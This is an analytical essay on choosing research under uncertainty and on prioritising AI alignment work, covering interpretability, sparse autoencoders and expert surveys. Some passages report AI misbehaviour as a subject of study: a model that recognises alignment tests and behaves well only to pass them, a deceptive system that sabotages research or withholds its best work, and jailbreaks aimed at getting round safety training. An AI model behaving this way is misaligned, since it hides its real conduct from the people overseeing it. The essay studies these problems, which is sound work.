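AI can shorten serial work if it makes each step faster. Suppose a project would take eight years at today's speed, and AI will triple the speed of all its steps two years from now. A team that starts today will have six years' work left when the faster tools arrive, and will finish four years from now. A team that waits for the faster tools will finish eight months later. The first team works sixteen months more than the second to finish eight months sooner, and could have spent those sixteen months on something else.

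If the eight years are instead spent following patients in a drug trial, AI can't shorten them, so waiting two years to start delays the result by two years. Researchers who expect much faster tools should start with the steps those tools won't speed up.

### How a deadline reorders projects

Research can lose its value on a particular date. A rival may publish first, or a government may have to decide on a policy before the study ends. Suppose a slow project takes eight years and is worth 100, while a quick one takes two years and is worth 20. Without a deadline, the slow project is better, because a team could finish only four quick ones in the same eight years, worth 80 in total.

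Now suppose a deadline has the same chance of arriving each year, and anything unfinished by then is worth nothing. If q is the chance that a year passes without the deadline, the slow project is worth 100q⁸ on average, and the four quick ones are together worth 20(q² + q⁴ + q⁶ + q⁸).

| Chance of the deadline each year | Slow project | Four quick projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 | 80 |
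| 5 percent | 66 | 62 |
| 10 percent | 43 | 49 |
| 20 percent | 17 | 30 |

The two plans are equal when 4q⁶ = 1 + q² + q⁴, which gives q ≈ 0.932, or a 6.8 percent chance each year that the deadline arrives. At that rate, the deadline has an even chance of arriving within about ten years. The slow project can therefore lose its lead even when the team will probably have time to finish it.

A funder who compared the slow project with only one quick project would put the crossing point much higher, at about 23.5 percent, because that comparison leaves out the other six years. The slow project also does better if its goal can be partly met, because a team that is halfway there at the deadline would still have something useful.

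Forecasts of AI progress can move such deadlines a long way. When Ord wrote in 2014, the median expert in a survey gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Only months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

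Whether the arrival of more capable AI is a deadline depends on the project. Work to prevent harm from AI may be worthless if it finishes too late. A biologist studying worms instead has a reason to postpone any steps that AI could soon do cheaply. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how a community divides its work. Unlike a single researcher, a community can keep some teams on projects that would produce results before an early deadline and others on projects that need a late one.

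### What AI labour can do now

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. It is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in about 19 months.

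A newer model can also save its users a lot of time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to speed up a program for training models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This was one task with an obvious measure of success, so the saving could be much smaller in research whose results are hard to score.

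The evidence on whole laboratories is mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

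Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole. About 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. A contribution could be a single instruction, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He spoke after further releases, so both accounts may be right.

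### What stays scarce

Cheap labour lowers the cost of trying a project, which helps long shots most. In the earlier example of Weitzman's rule, each project cost 5 to try. The long shot, which had a 20 percent chance of being worth 100, had a reservation value of 75, and the safer project had one of 50. If the cost falls to 1, the long shot's reservation value rises to 95, while the safer project's rises only to 58. A searcher should then be willing to try the long shot even after finding something worth 90.

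This advantage depends on someone being able to tell whether the long shot worked. If the result is uninformative, both reservation values rise by only 4, the amount saved on the trial. Judgement therefore becomes more valuable as trials get cheaper, but AI can't yet provide every kind of judgement needed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but this is harder for choosing a research direction, because success is slow to confirm.

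Computing power can become the limit too, and a change of limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose two projects are each worth 12.

| Project | Weeks of programming | Units of computing | Value per week | Value per unit of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small, carefully designed experiments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| One large training run | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

A laboratory short of programmers should prefer the training run to the small experiments, but the preference should reverse once AI does the programming and the laboratory is short of computing power instead. A funder who still ranks projects by how much staff time they need will then wrongly choose the training run.

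Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled how far such limits hold back research. If work other than coding takes half of a team's time, and the team can't substitute one kind of work for the other, even infinitely fast coding can at most double its output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further. This finding is evidence against a fixed limit in the near term, at least for a company that has a great deal of computing power and whose experiments usually produce a score. It is weaker evidence about fields that have to wait for patients, instruments or expert opinion.

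Which resources are scarce may also change before a grant ends. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, a model chose experiments better than human experts did when the goal was clear, so some kinds of judgement may soon stop being scarce too. A funder awarding a three-year grant could release the money for programming one year at a time, since the same work may cost much less in the second year. It could pay at the start for steps that AI won't speed up, such as enrolling patients.

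## Choosing AI alignment research without a test of final success

Alignment researchers want methods that will still work on AI systems more capable than people. They can try a method only on today's systems, so nobody can yet test whether it will work on those more capable ones. They still have to choose between research agendas, which are sets of projects built on shared assumptions about how to reach a goal.

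Researchers disagree about how well success on today's systems predicts success on later ones. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, expects a lot to break down once models are far more capable than people.

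Researchers also disagree about whether people will get a second chance at alignment. In the 2010s many thought humanity might have to get it right on the first try or face extinction. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, now argues that people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He thinks AI progress has been too smooth for any single new model to gain a decisive advantage.

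Suppose developers release ten generations of AI, and their alignment methods have a one in five chance of failing badly on each. If every failure is fatal, the chance of getting through all ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If people catch and repair 95 percent of failures in time, the chance of a fatal failure is only 1 percent per generation, and the chance of getting through all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Two researchers who agree on how often the methods fail can therefore disagree widely about the danger because they expect different shares of failures to be repaired in time.

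The same disagreement affects how much partial success is worth. If people can recover from failures, alignment looks like a graded goal, in which each better safeguard removes some of the risk. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. If people can't recover from the first serious failure, alignment is closer to a threshold goal, and a safeguard that works on every system except the most capable one may be worth little.

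### Research that people can check

Researchers can choose work that gives quick feedback. People often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't yet share a standard approach. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks this has led some of them to spend too much effort explaining their frameworks to one another. Kwa relies on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems the field already considers urgent. On this view, a researcher should find out which problems the rival camps think are important, then use their own methods to solve one.

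This requires the camps to agree on problems, which is easier than agreeing on methods. It gives less guidance when they also disagree about the problems. A camp that expects today's methods to fail on superhuman systems may not be impressed by any result on current systems.

In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check it.

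| How people check the work | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They see whether a number improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks | The number improves but the behaviour doesn't |
| They use experiments and sometimes proofs | Training a model to misbehave, then trying to detect it | They misinterpret the results |
| They can only think and argue about it | An overall strategy for building superhuman AI safely | No later result settles the argument |

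Carlsmith calls work in the last row "conceptual research." An idea belongs there only if neither experiments nor proofs help much in judging it. Einstein's theory of relativity took deep conceptual thinking, but physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions, so it doesn't count.

People have settled far more disputes in experimental science than in philosophy or forecasting the distant future. Carlsmith therefore hopes to automate experimental alignment research first. If AI systems did this work as well as the best human experts, they could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging research, such as splitting a long argument into steps small enough to check. People could then use the best of these methods to judge conceptual research written by AI.

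The plan could fail if a checking method works on questions with known answers but not on questions without them. Carlsmith replies that the AI systems need only match the best human researchers at this stage, and that people can already judge research of that standard to some extent. But experts often disagree about which alignment research is good, as they did in Baig and colleagues' comparison of safety proposals.

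Critics also argue that experiments depend on concepts more than the division suggests. Suppose one laboratory finds that nerve cells reabsorb a signalling chemical in 1 millisecond, and another finds that they take 10. Repeating the experiments won't settle the disagreement if each laboratory keeps getting its original result. Someone has to realise that the first laboratory measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells rather than how fast the cells reabsorb it. Carlsmith answers that people could test this explanation once somebody proposed it, so it would still count as checkable.

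That answer works for ideas an AI system proposes, but not for ideas it misses. People can often check whether the system is right about a hidden assumption it points out, but they can't as easily check its report that a paper has none. A deceptive system could also sabotage its research or hold back its best work. Carlsmith discusses this danger separately and considers it especially important to detect.

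### Where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in the field choose problems because they are easy, rather than because humanity must solve them to survive. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check its answers. After a few months she correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues, and funders keep supporting him.

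This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and funders renew only those who have results after six months. If 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second have results, 5 people remain on hard problems and 30 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50 to 14 percent, and another round at the same rates would reduce it to about 3 percent.

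Wentworth acknowledges that the model gives the same result whether the easy problems are useless or exactly the right ones to solve. The model explains how a field could drift towards easy work without anyone deciding that it should. Wentworth mostly assumes that the drift has led to the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument.

Wentworth also thinks individual researchers flinch from hard problems and then justify doing so. One common justification is that their work will help to align near-term AI, which will then help with the harder problems. This is very close to Carlsmith's plan. Wentworth expects researchers who are argued out of one justification to find another. That may be true, but researchers who were right to work on easier problems would give the same reasons, so giving them isn't evidence of flinching, and one has to judge whether the plan would work.

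As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD graduate and letting them form a largely separate community. In Wentworth's experience, such people can see ways to start on the hard problems. But a separate community could reward work that impresses only its own members. Kwa's standard would be a useful safeguard because it requires results that rival camps recognise.

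### Preparing for different levels of difficulty

A third position is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the field should prepare for several levels of difficulty. Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a scale that runs from trivial, through building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in mathematics, to impossible. A research agenda that suits a problem as hard as the steam engine may not help with one as hard as P versus NP.

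Suppose one more experimental team would raise the chance of a good outcome by 4 percentage points if results on today's models carry over to superhuman ones, and by nothing if they don't. One more theoretical team would raise it by 1 point either way. The experimental team is the better choice if results have more than a 25 percent chance of carrying over. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent should choose differently, even if they agree about every experiment so far.

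The two people may agree again once the field grows. If so many experimental teams are already at work that another would add only 1.5 points, the chance that results carry over has to exceed 67 percent for the experimental team to be the better choice. Neither person thinks the chance is that high, so both should now support the theoretical team.

The benefit of spreading effort across agendas depends on whether they would fail for different reasons. A tool that monitors what a model does and one that reads its internal state use different methods, but both may fail on later models if researchers have tested them only on today's. Critics object that effort spread across every level of difficulty may be too thin to succeed at any. This is a serious problem for agendas that need many people before they produce anything, but much less serious for theoretical work that a few people can do.

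Some research could also aim to find out how hard alignment is. People who expect it to be very hard could turn their reasons into predictions about existing systems, such as that a model trained to behave well will do so only when it recognises a test. Testing these predictions could be valuable even if it solved nothing, because a government that knew alignment could not be solved for decades would have much stronger grounds to stop the development of superhuman AI.

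### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. In a language model, text becomes long lists of numbers called activations, and most individual numbers have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to rewrite these lists in terms of recognisable concepts. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

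where each d is a fixed pattern and each z is how strongly that pattern is present. The patterns are called latents. Training rewards the autoencoder for approximating x closely while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one concept, such as a request for something harmful.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare a sparse autoencoder's latents with, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task. They reasoned that if a technique would one day achieve ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible.

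The task was to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak (text designed to bypass a model's safety training). The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

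| What the detector used | Result |
|---|---|
| All the activations (the linear probe) | Nearly perfect, even on the new prompts |
| One latent | Much worse, and couldn't fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 latents | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, clearly worse than the probe on new ones |
| Latents from an autoencoder given extra training on chat data | Closed about half the gap to the probe |
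| A linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations | Significantly worse than the ordinary probe on new prompts |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information needed for the task. The team had expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, since it had learned from labelled examples. The results on new prompts surprised them more, because they had thought a detector based on a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on irrelevant details.

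The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team find irrelevant formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team removed before the test. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on those differences. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find.

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified changing direction, but other projects had also been disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks that had looked promising, such as spotting low-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. Rajamanoharan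 and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both projects, so the findings are not fully independent.

The DeepMind team decided to set aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for now and keep using the existing ones as tools. It suspected the field had invested too much in them, though it didn't think everyone should stop. This is a judgement about opportunity cost, since too many researchers can work on a technique even when it is useful.

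The weakest step in Smith and colleagues' argument about sparse autoencoders is the assumption that a technique with a great future should already be useful. The laser, for example, was no use for telephone calls until optical fibre improved. Smith and colleagues accept that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that someone will fix. Their better argument is that after so much work, it shouldn't be so difficult to find convincing cases where sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods.

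### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

The team went further in a later essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They argue that researchers should measure their progress with proxy tasks, which give objective feedback and stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet. They also argue that researchers should ask, before choosing a task, whether success at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

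Nanda and colleagues apply this to their own work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how closely the autoencoders approximated activations with few latents. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what that meant for anything they wanted to do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns that this measure may be a poor proxy for useful tasks. The team now think they would have learned faster from practical tests. This is a judgement in hindsight about an approach they didn't take at the time, but it is plausible because practical tests did change their minds.

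Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern v associated with recognising a test. They then subtracted some of this pattern while the model was running, replacing the activations x with x − av, where a sets the strength. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this much simpler method.

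The example supports using simple methods on urgent problems. The 8 percent is harder to interpret, since changing a model's activations might cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work.

They also warn that people who optimise a proxy too hard will stop making progress on the real goal. For example, a lie detector might do well on a test by catching only models that openly write down their plan to lie. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without advancing the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the new direction but identifies over-optimising a proxy as a risk throughout the approach.

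*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the field can't pursue both understanding and practical results, because work on results will displace work on understanding. It criticises a method that describes a model's internal state in words, because people can't trace which part of the state produced the description and the system that writes it may invent things. But a proxy task can test understanding too. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers had to find it.

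A critic in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a more basic objection. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, so asking researchers for such explanations may prevent the most important discoveries. The critic also worries that much of the field no longer even tries to solve alignment. Another participant replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both arguments are incomplete, because Newton and Darwin were picked for their success, and a record of modest improvements is less reassuring if alignment succeeds only past some threshold.

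In the same discussion, a long-standing sceptic calls the disappointing results "entirely foreseeable". This is more than hindsight, because the sceptic had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety. But leaving it out was not a prediction of which experiments would fail, or when.

### The defence of full understanding

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda says that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to fully understand how neural networks work, for two reasons. First, a model hiding its intentions may behave exactly like an honest one, so people may have to look inside to tell them apart. Second, if people know why a method works, it is more likely to work on future systems, or at least to show signs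 of trouble before it fails.

Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit, the small part of a network responsible for some behaviour, can test the claim by disabling everything else and seeing whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

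The comparison makes the newer method look somewhat better than it is, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers worked on an existing one. Gao expects that people can extend the method to existing models. The next milestone would be a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. That would still be far from understanding a model in use today, though Gao thinks the lessons from each model would help with the next.

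Every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. Researchers therefore measure progress with weaker tests and hope to move gradually to stronger ones. A critic replying to Gao doubts that they can pass the strictest tests, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind and can't rule out that some hidden structure makes an explanation wrong. If Gao would accept explanations that are merely more reliable, the critic sees little difference between Gao's approach and the practical one.

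The two sides disagree less about funding than the titles of their pieces suggest. Gao wants ambitious work to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several, but think the next researcher to join the field would do more good on practical tasks. They still disagree about how to judge ambitious work. Nanda and colleagues want to judge it by its practical results too, while Gao would judge it by how faithfully it explains a model.

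*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also argues that interpretability has already led to better AI systems. For example, discovering a mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns helped people design new kinds of model. This is good evidence that understanding models can be useful. But most of the paper's examples concern performance, so they don't show that interpretability will make AI safer. A list of successes also can't show how often such research turns out to be useful.

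Neither approach is short of researchers. Wiblin says in his introduction to the interview that interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on the practical approach. A funder could reasonably support some of each, but would find it harder to justify paying for further small improvements in how closely sparse autoencoders approximate activations, since both research teams that tested them found this closeness a doubtful guide to their usefulness.

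### What surveys of experts show

Funders can also ask experts to rank research areas. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security for *Expert Survey*, and 53 responded. They rated areas within their own expertise from 1 to 5 on whether resolving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They used the same scale to rate whether another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

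O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 areas by the product of their two average ratings, leaving out another 29 that had too few responses. The table shows some of the areas most relevant to the disputes above.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
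| Debate between AI systems (Bob's subject) | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Getting AI systems to reveal what they know (Alice's subject) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Analysing features and circuits | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 |

The experts rated Alice's subject slightly more important and slightly less tractable than Bob's, as Wentworth would expect, but with so few experts these differences are far too small to mean much. They agreed closely about applying interpretability methods, which had one of the five lowest variances in the survey, but disagreed sharply about circuits, which had the second highest. The average importance ratings of these two areas differ by 0.95 points, only about 1.4 times the standard error if the two sets of ratings are independent, so the disagreement about circuits is better established than their low rank.

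The top of the ranking could also have changed easily. Research on predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with a perfect score for importance from three people. If a fourth had given it a 3, it would have dropped to joint fourth. Most of the people invited had written papers in the areas they rated, so they may have favoured their own subjects. Responses were anonymous, so this cannot be checked.

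A larger sample wouldn't fix the mismatch between the survey's two questions. The importance question is about completely resolving an area's challenges, while the tractability question is only about measurable advances. Multiplying the two ratings is reasonable for a graded goal, but it can greatly overrate work towards a threshold goal. The word "measurable" also builds in a preference for quick feedback, so the survey can't settle the dispute with Wentworth about whether that preference is right.

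The areas left out may still be important. They include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which METR and the leading companies now follow closely. The survey closed in March 2025, so funders should treat it as a record of opinion at that time.

Priorities can rank very differently by importance than by cost-effectiveness. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on more than 20 experts and ranks work on protecting AI systems from theft and attack, a neighbouring field to alignment, by each measure. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, while a shared library of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six most cost-effective priorities were among the ten most important.

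Three of the researchers had a financial interest in the results because they work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The report discloses this, and independent reviewers checked whether it had affected the recommendations. The review was a sensible precaution, but a funder should still ask whether experts without such interests would give the same ranking.

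### Looking back at safety grants

Past grants could show whether the people choosing alignment research are good at it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement lists 21 grantees who received $875,150 in total, an average of about $42,000 each. The fund's managers chose them through independent votes and discussion. They also published some of their reasoning, which later reviewers would have to guess with most funders.

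Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked back at each of the fund's early grants using public information, without contacting the grantees. One aim was to see how much an outsider could discover with little effort. Papers and websites are easier to find this way than skills someone gained or a bad idea they abandoned. The method may therefore repeat the bias Wentworth describes, by counting Bob as a success and Alice as a failure.

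The most detailed judgements stayed private because a mistaken public verdict could harm the person it concerned. This is a good reason for discretion, especially when a reasonable gamble has failed, but privacy also makes the review harder for others to check. A funder could publish the totals for each kind of grant and let a few outside reviewers see the individual verdicts.

A round of 21 grants is also too small a sample for judging a fund by its rare big successes. If one grant in fifty is a big success, the round has a 65 percent chance of containing none. Reviewers can learn more about ordinary failures, such as grantees not finishing what they proposed, because these are common enough to count.

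### Forecasts that agendas could register now

No one can soon check a forecast of an agenda's final success, but its supporters can also forecast intermediate results. A forecast is most useful if supporters of a rival agenda would give the same result a different probability. The table suggests such forecasts for the positions above.

| Position | Forecast to register | What would count against it |
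|---|---|---|
| Practical interpretability | A detector chosen on today's models will still beat simple baselines on models released two years later | A simple baseline does as well |
| Ambitious interpretability | By a stated date, some method will score above zero on the strictest current test | Every method still scores zero |
| Carlsmith's plan | Reviewers with AI help will find most of the errors that organisers have hidden in conceptual arguments | They find no more than reviewers without it |
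| Wentworth's hard problems | Within five years, a group of new recruits will produce a result that rival camps consider important | Only their own community values it |

Suppose people who expect results to carry over give the first forecast, that the detector will still work, a 70 percent chance, and people who don't give it 20 percent. A funder who thinks the two views equally likely should raise the probability of the first view to 78 percent if the detector still works, and lower it to 27 percent if it doesn't. If both groups had said 70 percent, even an impressive result would have left each view at 50 percent.

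The forecasts should name the baselines and the judges, because the history of sparse autoencoders shows how much an evaluation depends on a strong comparison. Supporters should also say beforehand what they would do after a failure. If they would continue exactly as before, the funder need not pay for the test.

Some people expect today's alignment methods to work well until AI becomes superhuman and only then to fail. Their forecasts for the next few years may match everyone else's, so early successes would not be evidence against their view. They could still record in advance which warning signs they expect first and how capable a model must be to show them. Researchers could then look for those signs in each new generation of models.
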